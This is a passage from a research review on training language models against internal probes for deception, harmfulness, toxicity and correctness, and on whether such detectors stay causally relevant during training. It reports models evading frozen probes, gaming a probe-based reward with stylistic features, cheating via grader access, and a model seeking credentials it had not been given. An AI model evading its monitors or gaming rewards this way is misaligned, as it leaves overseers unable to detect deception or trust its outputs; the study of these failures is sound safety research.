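None of this shows whether a causal detector is harder to evade. The probe reads the original model's activations as it processes a response, not those of the model being trained, so training can lower the score only by changing the text, not by changing how the model represents its lies. The probe also reads the last token of each response, when the lie is already complete, so the activations it reads can't have produced that lie. Cundy and Gleave add that the probe relies somewhat on a response's syntax, which suggests that it partly detects a correlate of deception. The experiment tests how training trades off honesty against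 evasive wording, but not whether what the probe detects plays a causal role in the trained model.

### Frozen and adaptive probes for harmfulness

Training can change the activations themselves when gradients pass through a probe that reads the model being trained. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) used this design to compare frozen and adaptive probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, gives a longer account of what appears to be the same research. These experiments test whether a model helps with dangerous requests, so they bear on the argument about deception only by analogy.

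The researchers began with two models that comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct had never learned to refuse them, and ablation had removed the refusals from a modified Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 benign responses. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered 16 requests, half of them harmful, and the gradient lowered any probe score on those answers that was too high. A KL penalty kept the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions close to the original.

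The table gives results for the linear probe. Harmfulness is the average score an automatic judge gave to the answers to 40 dangerous requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1. AUROC is measured with a linear probe refitted after training.

| Probe during training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, AUROC | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
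| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch at each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Training against the frozen probe reduced the probe's penalty to zero, but the answers remained largely harmful. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted in the same direction, past the probe's fixed threshold, and were as easy to tell apart as before. This is the constant shift from the two-number example, where a new threshold would repair the detector.

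But this result fits poorly with the premise about cost. In that example, a model that gains nothing by lying stops lying when training pushes c down, because nothing makes the later layers compensate. Nothing rewarded harmful answers here either, but the model kept giving them. The probe's direction may have had little influence on whether the model complied. Alternatively, the KL penalty may have made the later layers compensate. To keep the model's answers to ordinary requests the same, those layers had to respond to the shifted activations as they had to the old ones, and the same adjustment would have preserved the harmful answers. Swapping values along the probe's direction before training could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Libon and colleagues don't report such a test.

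Adaptive probes were updated as the activations moved, so the models could no longer evade them easily. In some runs, the probes ended up almost at right angles to their original directions. With adaptive probes, harmfulness fell steeply in both models.

Neel Nanda expected that repeatedly retraining a probe would push a model towards being unreadable by probes in general. The last row of the table doesn't support this, since a refitted linear probe works as well on the trained model as on the original. Some later layers did become harder to read, but only when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch, which is faint evidence for his prediction. The test was mild, though, because the runs lasted 50 steps and, with no reward for harmful answers, training put little pressure on the model to develop an encoding that probes couldn't read. A fairer test would also reward the unwanted behaviour,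 as Cundy and Gleave did.

The models trained with continuously updated probes scored lower on harmfulness but openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Many, especially from Mistral, were broken text, so some of the fall in harmfulness came from models that had stopped answering coherently.

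Two further tests gave conflicting evidence about how deeply the training had changed the models. Ablating refusal directions made an ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct comply with dangerous requests, raising its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but it raised the scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes by at most 0.07. However, fine-tuning one of these models on 400 harmless conversations raised its score from 0.09 to 0.83, so the effect of the training was easy to undo by accident. The same fine-tuning barely changed the ordinary Llama model's score.

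### What a working probe says about behaviour

The refitted probes help with monitoring a model after training, but they don't show whether it behaves well. In the table, they work equally well on the models that remained harmful and on those that didn't. In one of the harmless recipes, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may be responding to the topic of the request.

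*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same separation without any training against a detector. In 84 of 138 runs that fine-tuned aligned models on harmless data, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The harmfulness of the requests stayed linearly readable in these runs, so a model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

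### Deception probes and honesty under pressure

Libon and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in text before it answers, against deception probes. They fitted the probes to the model's activations on honest and dishonest responses from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench, using the part in which the lies follow an instruction to deceive. They then penalised the probes' scores at 16 layers during training and updated the probes after every step.

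The trained models were tested on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which puts models under pressure to lie. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the answer the model gives without that pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% when the detector used one linear probe per layer, and to 75% when it combined several per layer. Given a prompt for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained one replied that the fossils prove the animal was real. The trained models' answers remained coherent, unlike many of those in the harmfulness experiments.

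This is the most direct evidence so far that passing gradients through a deception probe can make a model more honest, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers saved up to 30 versions of the model during training and chose the one with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. They reported its score on the same 100 prompts they used to choose it, which exaggerates the gain because they picked the best of many noisy scores. They also reported honesty results only for continuously updated probes, so it isn't clear whether a frozen probe would have failed here as it did for harmfulness.

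A refitted linear probe separated instructed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, about the same as before. On MASK, its AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training against the probes thus reduced a kind of lie that they were not very good at recognising. Perhaps the two kinds of lie share a cause that training weakened, or perhaps the model learned to correct false claims more often. The scores and AUROCs cannot show which explanation is right, because the experiments did not test whether the probes' directions influence lying.

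### Labelling compared with a penalty

Wehner and Fritz studied toxicity, which is easier to judge than honesty because it is visible in the text. They compared a probe that labels data with a probe that passes its gradient to the model. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to reply to toxic online comments.

In the first method, the original model wrote five replies to each comment, and the replies that the probe scored least and most toxic became a pair for DPO. As in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the probe was applied only to the original model and no gradient passed through it. Unlike in that experiment, the labels never favoured the unwanted behaviour. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 15% when the researchers averaged the scores of ten probes. It fell to 11% when they replaced the probe with an ordinary text classifier.

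Unexpectedly, toxicity was easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. A refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 with ten, but 0.770 with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features the probe uses because it needs them to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. They may be right, but each figure comes from a single training run, and they describe their results as noisy.

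In the second method, the model learned to reproduce toxic comments while a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity counted towards the loss. Wehner and Fritz had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. This is the unfavourable case in the premise about cost, because every example trains the model towards toxic writing. On 100 test comments, training without the probe raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and training with it raised the share to 35%. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the probe up to a thousand times as much weight, and the share never fell below 32%.

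The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.942 after this training, and a refitted probe's was 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe the scores of toxic and harmless text fell together while their order stayed the same, much as in the frozen harmfulness runs. If so, a fixed threshold would start to miss toxic text, which AUROC wouldn't show.

The penalty may also have achieved so little because it applied to the activations that the model computed while processing other people's comments. The experiment did not test whether those activations have much causal effect on the toxicity of the model's own replies.

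### Choosing between answers without changing the activations

An earlier experiment left the language model's weights alone. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to the activations of a reward model. They then changed the reward for a response t to

R(t) − λ · S(t)

where R is the original reward, S is the probe's score and λ sets its weight. A separate language model wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest adjusted reward.

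The sycophancy test used requests for feedback on 300 poems, varying whether the user claimed to like or dislike each one. Choosing from more responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less under the adjusted reward.

This was early evidence that a probe's score could improve a model's behaviour. But it tests only whether the probe is accurate enough to choose between existing responses, and a probe that detects a correlate of sycophancy can do that too. Papadatos and Freedman considered that the probe might detect a spurious feature such as agreement. They looked at the scores of individual words in an example and found the lowest on phrases such as "true to your values". This makes the probe more plausible but doesn't show that the feature it detects causes sycophancy.

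Prasad and colleagues changed the model's weights, but their reward probes for hallucination read a frozen copy of the model. Their full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction came from other probes that flagged doubtful claims during use and prompted the model to correct them. By itself, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This is encouraging, but the reward never depended on the trained model's activations.

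### Training a model to lie detectably

All the experiments described so far used a detector to discourage something. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 experiment posted online, tried to make a model's lies easier to detect. It fitted a probe to Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-playing scenarios, then fine-tuned the model to reduce the probe's errors, with a KL penalty to preserve the model's other abilities. Training therefore rewarded the model for giving lies and honest answers more distinct activations.

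The probe became better at recognising lies in role-playing scenarios that the model had not trained on, but worse on two other sets, in which the model lied because of an instruction or a different kind of incentive. Training fewer weights recovered some of the lost performance, but never all of it.

The author proposes two explanations. Training may have strengthened something that accompanies lies throughout the role-playing data but isn't really connected to deception, or it may have strengthened a real aspect of deception that is rare in the other datasets. The author prefers the second explanation but gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the first.

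Either way, the experiment shows a problem, unrelated to evasion, with the argument's first premise, which assumes that the score depends on the same representation R throughout training. Training favoured cooperation with the probe, but what the probe detected still drifted towards whatever separated the examples in one dataset. The experiment tested only one model and did not measure whether it lied more or less often afterwards.

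### Comparing the experiments

The table summarises the designs and outcomes. "Gradient" means that a gradient passed through the detector into the model. The last column gives the AUROC of a newly fitted probe unless otherwise noted.

| Experiment | Detector | Gradient | Frozen or adaptive | Behaviour after training | Fresh probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie labelling, online (GRPO) | Linear probe on the original model | No | Frozen | Over 85% lies with a weak probe, as low as 7% with a sensitive one | Not reported |
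| Lie labelling, offline (DPO) | Linear probe on the original model | No | Frozen | Under 25% lies at realistic detection rates | Not reported |
| Harmfulness | Linear probe | Yes | Frozen | Still largely harmful | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Harmfulness | Linear probe | Yes | Adaptive | Much less harmful, with some broken text | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Honesty under pressure | One or more probes at each of 16 layers | Yes | Adaptive | Honest answers up from 47% to between 63% and 75% | 0.98 to 0.99 on instructed lies |
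| Toxicity labelling (DPO) | One or ten linear probes on the original model | No | Frozen | Toxic replies down from 23% to 14 or 15% | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Toxicity penalty on toxic data | One or ten linear probes | Yes | Frozen | Toxic replies up from 22% to 35% (38% without the probe) | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | Linear probe on a reward model | No | Frozen | Less sycophantic | Not applicable, since no weights changed |
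| Hallucination | Probes on a frozen copy | No | Frozen | 10% fewer hallucinations from the model alone | Original probes still worked |
| Detectable lying | Linear probe | Yes, to increase its accuracy | Frozen | Not measured | Original probe better on role-play, worse elsewhere |

Some GRPO runs produced dishonest models even though no gradient passed through the detector, and letting the gradient through didn't always produce evasion. Whether training also rewarded the unwanted behaviour explains more of the pattern. It did in two of the bad outcomes, through points for undetected lies or through toxic examples. The exception is the frozen harmfulness probe, which failed without any such reward.

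None of these studies first measured whether its detectors were causally relevant and then compared detectors of equal accuracy. Libon and colleagues came closest to matching accuracy. They trained against both the single linear probe and a non-linear detector that draws 16 boundaries and flags a token that crosses any of them. The two were about equally good at recognising harmful answers in the original models, but with continuous updating, the Llama model's harmfulness fell to 0.22 with the linear probe and to 0.05 with the non-linear detector.

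Equally accurate detectors can therefore differ as training signals, but these results don't establish that causal relevance explains the difference. When the researchers retrained the detectors from scratch at each step, the order reversed, and the linear probe gave the lower score (0.10 against 0.22). The non-linear detector can also impose several constraints at once, which might help even if it detects only correlates. The researchers did use that detector to steer Mistral's activations, which is the general kind of intervention needed to test causal relevance, but they did so to compare steering with training as ways of reducing harm. They did not use the results to predict which detector would work better in training.

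Another experiment suggests that some other property of a detector may matter more than its accuracy. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that researchers trained a model to solve programming problems and gave it access to the function that graded its work, so that it could cheat. Penalizing the model using a probe that was about 80% accurate eliminated the cheating in every run. This worked better than using a monitor that knew the correct answers but whose accuracy the researchers had deliberately reduced to 90%. They speculate that the probe detected precursors of cheating, which would place what it reads earlier in the causal chain than the cheating itself. They also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs. Intervening on the supposed precursors before training would have shown whether they cause cheating or only tend to precede it.

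## How causal relevance changes as a model is trained

Even if researchers had intervened on those supposed precursors and shown that they cause cheating, the result would hold only for the model before training. An intervention measures what the later layers do with an activation at one set of weights, and training changes the weights. A detector that reads a cause of deception at the start of training may therefore read only a correlate by the end, or the reverse.

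The two-number example shows how easily a correlate can become a cause. Suppose the tendency to lie is t = uc + vs, with u = 2 and v = 0 at the start, and training changes only u and v. The gradient for u is the slope of the loss with respect to t, multiplied by c, and the gradient for v is the same slope multiplied by s. Whenever the model lies, c and s are both 1, so training changes v as fast as u.

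If a developer now rewards honest answers and training lowers t from 2 to 0.5, gradient descent gives u = 1.25 and v = −0.75. The model has stopped lying, but s has become a cause of its behaviour because it now suppresses lying. Setting s to 0 raises t to 1.25, and the model lies again. A developer who later penalised the model for triggering a detector that reads s would undo the improvement.

### Directions that keep or lose their effect

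Ordinary training can have very different effects on different directions. Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and a fine-tune on the public Tulu 3 data. For each model they computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They removed a direction on 100 harmful requests to see whether the model would stop refusing, and added it on 100 harmless ones to see whether the model would start. The table gives the share of answers that opened with a refusal.

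| Model and intervention | No intervention | Model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, removed on harmful requests | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Base, added on harmless requests | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Tulu fine-tune, removed on harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Tulu fine-tune, added on harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct, removed on harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
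| Instruct, added on harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Adding the base model's direction produces many refusals in the base model and in the Tulu fine-tune, but hardly any in the Instruct model. A researcher who had tested the direction before training could not have known which of these results to expect afterwards. (Part of the lost effect may be a matter of scale, since the added vector keeps the length it had in the base model.)

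The direction that separates true statements from false ones was much more durable. On six datasets, the base model's direction shifted the Instruct model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" judgements about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. That is mildly encouraging for deception detectors, which may depend on how a model represents the truth.

The training method, as well as the data, affects which components are causally relevant. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests, with closely matched prompts, and then used activation patching to find the components responsible for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head after plain fine-tuning, but an MLP block in another layer after fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety. In all three base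 models, the refusal directions moved away from the original direction and from each other.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model offered only to selected partners, describes a similar experience. The researchers tried to explain how post-training had changed the model's misbehaviour. They took transcripts of misaligned actions, cut them off just before the action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common in the final model, while deception and concealment were modestly less common.

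The researchers then looked for sparse autoencoder features that could explain the changes, but this was difficult because the causal effects of individual features "often changed over the course of post-training". A feature could therefore become more active without a matching change in the behaviour it used to influence. Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal, so a feature's causal effects can change without training against a detector. The card doesn't report how many features changed or by how much. The autoencoder also came from a single snapshot of the model, so some of its features may have described other snapshots poorly.

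Even at one set of weights, a feature's effect may not have a consistent sign. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, while stronger amplification made it less common. Like s in the example above, such a feature can accompany misbehaviour and also help restrain it.

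### A readable representation whose link to behaviour weakened

A probe can also remain accurate while the behaviour it used to accompany weakens. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* showed this with 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models. The researchers fitted harmfulness probes to the original models and kept the probes frozen. The probes read each model at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer begins. Before fine-tuning, they were almost perfect at both tokens.

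After every fine-tune, the probe at the end of the request still had an AUROC of at least 0.9987, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The probe just before the answer still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but the gap between the two groups had shrunk. Where refusal had weakened, the gap was typically only 38% of its original size, measured in standard deviations, and the probe's old threshold missed 39% of the harmful requests. The gap stayed at 87% of its original size where refusal had held up.

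The researchers also tested some of the models during fine-tuning. The table gives medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal.

| Training step | Separation kept at the end of the request | Separation kept just before the answer | Rise in harmful compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 25 | 101% | 50% | 9 |
| 50 | 101% | 46% | 18 |
| 100 | 102% | 46% | 20 |
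| 200 | 102% | 45% | 22 |

The probes' accuracy before fine-tuning didn't indicate that only one would follow the change in refusal. Neither probe was used in the training, so evasion can't explain the difference.

The study does not measure causal relevance, and the researchers make no causal claim about either token. The change just before the answer came early and was largest for the requests that the models went on to answer. This is consistent with the change causing the weaker refusals, but it could also merely accompany them. The representation at the end of the request may never have had much influence on refusal. Swapping its value between harmful and harmless requests, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether its influence fell.

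If training weakens the link between c and lying, a deception detector that reads c could make successful training look like a failure. Suppose training reduces the later layers' weight on c from 2 to 0.4. On prompts where the model used to lie, c is still 1 and the detector still flags the answer, but the tendency to lie is only 0.4, so the model is honest. A developer who relied on the detector would see no progress and might keep penalising a representation that no longer causes any lies.

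### A direction that may have become causal

The most direct comparison of a probe's causal effect before and after training against it is a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026). It studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters. The model played Countdown, a game in which it must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 by writing 97 − 46 + 11. A program called the verifier gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one, and 0 for anything else.

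Reinforcement learning with the verifier's score as the reward raised accuracy from 29% to 55%. After training, a linear probe on the token that ends the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. Wrong answers in this game are mistakes rather than deception, but a program can always check whether they are true.

Yeung and Ramaswamy first steered the model along the probe's direction and compared the results with steering by the same amount in a random direction. Across three strengths, the difference in accuracy ranged from −7 to +2 percentage points. They concluded that the probe's direction can be used to detect correctness but not to control it. The steering may instead have come too late, because the reasoning may already have contained the equation that the answer repeats.

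They then trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's estimate of correctness as the only reward. No gradient passed through the probe, although they describe this setup as giving the model gradient access to it. Training could still change the activations as well as the text, because the probe read a copy of the model that they regularly replaced with the latest checkpoint.

The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the verifier's average score fell by 25 points, from 0.57 to 0.32. The two scores stayed fairly close for about 30 steps before they separated. In a second run, which started from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, they separated almost at once, and accuracy on the model's first answer fell by 22 points, from 29% to 7%. (By that measure, the first run lost 31 points.)

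In both runs, the model learned to produce stylistic features that used to accompany correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted markers of a structured, step-by-step style. In the original model, 15% of responses contained at least three markers, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After the second run, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One response used each of its four numbers exactly once, as the rules require, but reached 84 instead of the target of 25.

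Finally, they repeated the steering test on the model from the first run. The table gives the accuracy at each steering strength, expressed as a multiple of the activations' average length.

| Strength | Before, probe's direction | Before, random direction | After, probe's direction | After, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
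| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

The probe's direction now did 8.3 points better than the random one at strength 1. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested the direction of a different correctness probe that was not used in the reward. This second direction is almost at right angles to the first, and at the same strength it did 1.5 points worse than a random direction. They conclude that training turned the rewarded direction into a partial cause of correct answers.

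The evidence for this is weak. The first steering test used 97 partly completed responses, so the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 20% is about 6 points, and the 8.3-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. (The later percentages fit 194 answers better than 97, perhaps because the model answered twice from each starting point. Even if all 194 were independent, the difference would be only about two standard errors.) The claim that training changed the effect depends on the rise from 2.1 to 8.3 points, which is less than one standard error. These calculations treat the answers as unpaired, and comparing the two directions on each response might give a more precise result.

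The pattern in the table is not convincing either. Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no steering, and most of the 8.3-point difference arose because steering along the random direction lowered accuracy. At strength 2, accuracy was 5 points higher with the random direction than with the probe's. The unsteered model scored 23.7% in the main test and 27.8% in the test of the other probe's direction, so chance or the choice of problems can move the results by several points. Reliably detecting an effect of 8 points would take about 380 answers for each direction, and several random directions instead of one.

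*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) provides better support for the general idea. It used the same tests on Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mazes. After training, the model's actions depended substantially more on a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The training rewarded the maze task and not a probe, so a direction can apparently gain influence without being the target of training. This result also comes from a single run.

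If the effect that Yeung and Ramaswamy found is real, it is a problem for anyone who tests detectors only after training. Their probe would have failed a causal test before training and passed one afterwards, even though using it as the reward had ruined the model's accuracy. A causal effect found after training may have been created by that training, so it can't show that the detector was a good choice at the start.

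### Limiting the probe's influence

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe in ways that gave it less control. In the simplest, which involved no further training, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and they used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The probe's stylistic bias did little harm here because the model had not learned to exploit it.

One training design multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. In another, the model wrote eight responses to each problem and trained on the four that the probe scored highest, with the verifier's score as the reward. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% with the multiplied reward and 59.8% with the selection, compared with 58.3% with the verifier alone. Neither gain was statistically significant when only one response per problem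 was counted. The selection did change the model's style, reducing the average number of answers per response from 1.83 to 0.91.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also proposed using the probe only to reduce noise. Reinforcement learning usually compares each response's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. Under their proposal, the baseline would be the probe's average score on those other responses. Because this baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored, it doesn't change which responses training favours on average. The model would therefore gain nothing by fooling the probe, but they have not tested this design.

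They conclude that the less the probe's score directly drives training, the better the outcome. However, in every training design that avoided the collapse, the verifier supplied or capped the reward, so the results may show only that a perfect verifier is a better training signal than a probe. Developers who want to train against deception usually have no such verifier, and would have little need for the probe if they did.

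### Repeating causal tests during training

Since causal relevance can change, a developer who relies on it should measure it again at checkpoints during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They computed a refusal direction in each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained the models further in several ways, and then steered each trained model along both the old direction and one recomputed from its new activations. If the old direction has lost its effect but the new one works, the representation has rotated, and a refitted detector may still read a representation that causes the behavior. If neither works, the model no longer responds to this kind of steering.

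Most of the training methods preserved the effect of the old direction. One of them used the direction in a frozen copy of the model to score how strongly each training response expressed refusal, then used the scores to adjust how much the model learned from each pair of responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced harmful responses to 4.0%, compared with 21.7% after ordinary preference training. A direction can therefore influence training and keep its causal role, at least when a frozen copy computes the scores.

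The exception was a method that pushed the model away from refusal on selected examples during training, so that it had to learn to refuse more strongly. Afterwards, both the old and the new directions were less effective at making the model comply, presumably because it had learned to refuse despite the push.

A developer who updates the detector during training needs to repeat the causal test on the updated version. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) proposes re-estimating a representation as training proceeds, but doesn't test the idea. It also notes that even a stable direction may be causally irrelevant. Refitting restores a probe's accuracy on its labels, but the refitted probe may detect a correlate of deception even if the original detected a cause. Some of the adaptive harmfulness probes described earlier ended up almost perpendicular to their original directions, so a causal test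 of the original probe would have revealed little about the final one.

The tests should be most frequent early in training. In the benign fine-tunes, more than half of the separation just before the answer could disappear within the first 50 steps, so a developer who tested only at the end would not know when or how it happened.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tested directions in six models at eight checkpoints each and compared their effects with those of random edits of the same size. Five of the 48 results were at least two standard deviations from what random edits would produce, and chance alone would give about two such results. Only one of the five had the expected sign. It appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. This effect may have been real, because it also appeared in an earlier round of testing. Tests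 at only the start and end of training would have missed it. A developer should choose the number of test questions in advance and retest any surprising result on new questions.

Average effects can hide early signs that a model is evading the detector. Suppose that swapping values along the detector's direction turns 90% of lies into honest answers at one checkpoint and 60% at a later one. The direction still has a large causal effect, but the swap now fails to change 40% of lies, perhaps because the model has started to use another representation. Developers should track these lies and look for what they have in common. This won't reveal a second cause of lying that is active only in situations the test doesn't cover.

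The test also requires the model to lie. If it has stopped lying on the test questions, researchers can still try to induce a lie by swapping in a value from an earlier one, but they can't check what causes the lies it tells elsewhere. Each test covers only one checkpoint, so researchers can't use it to predict what the next updates will do. A direction may have its full causal effect even when the model could easily start storing the same information somewhere else. To find out how easily, a developer would have to continue training a separate copy of the model against the detector and count that copy's lies.
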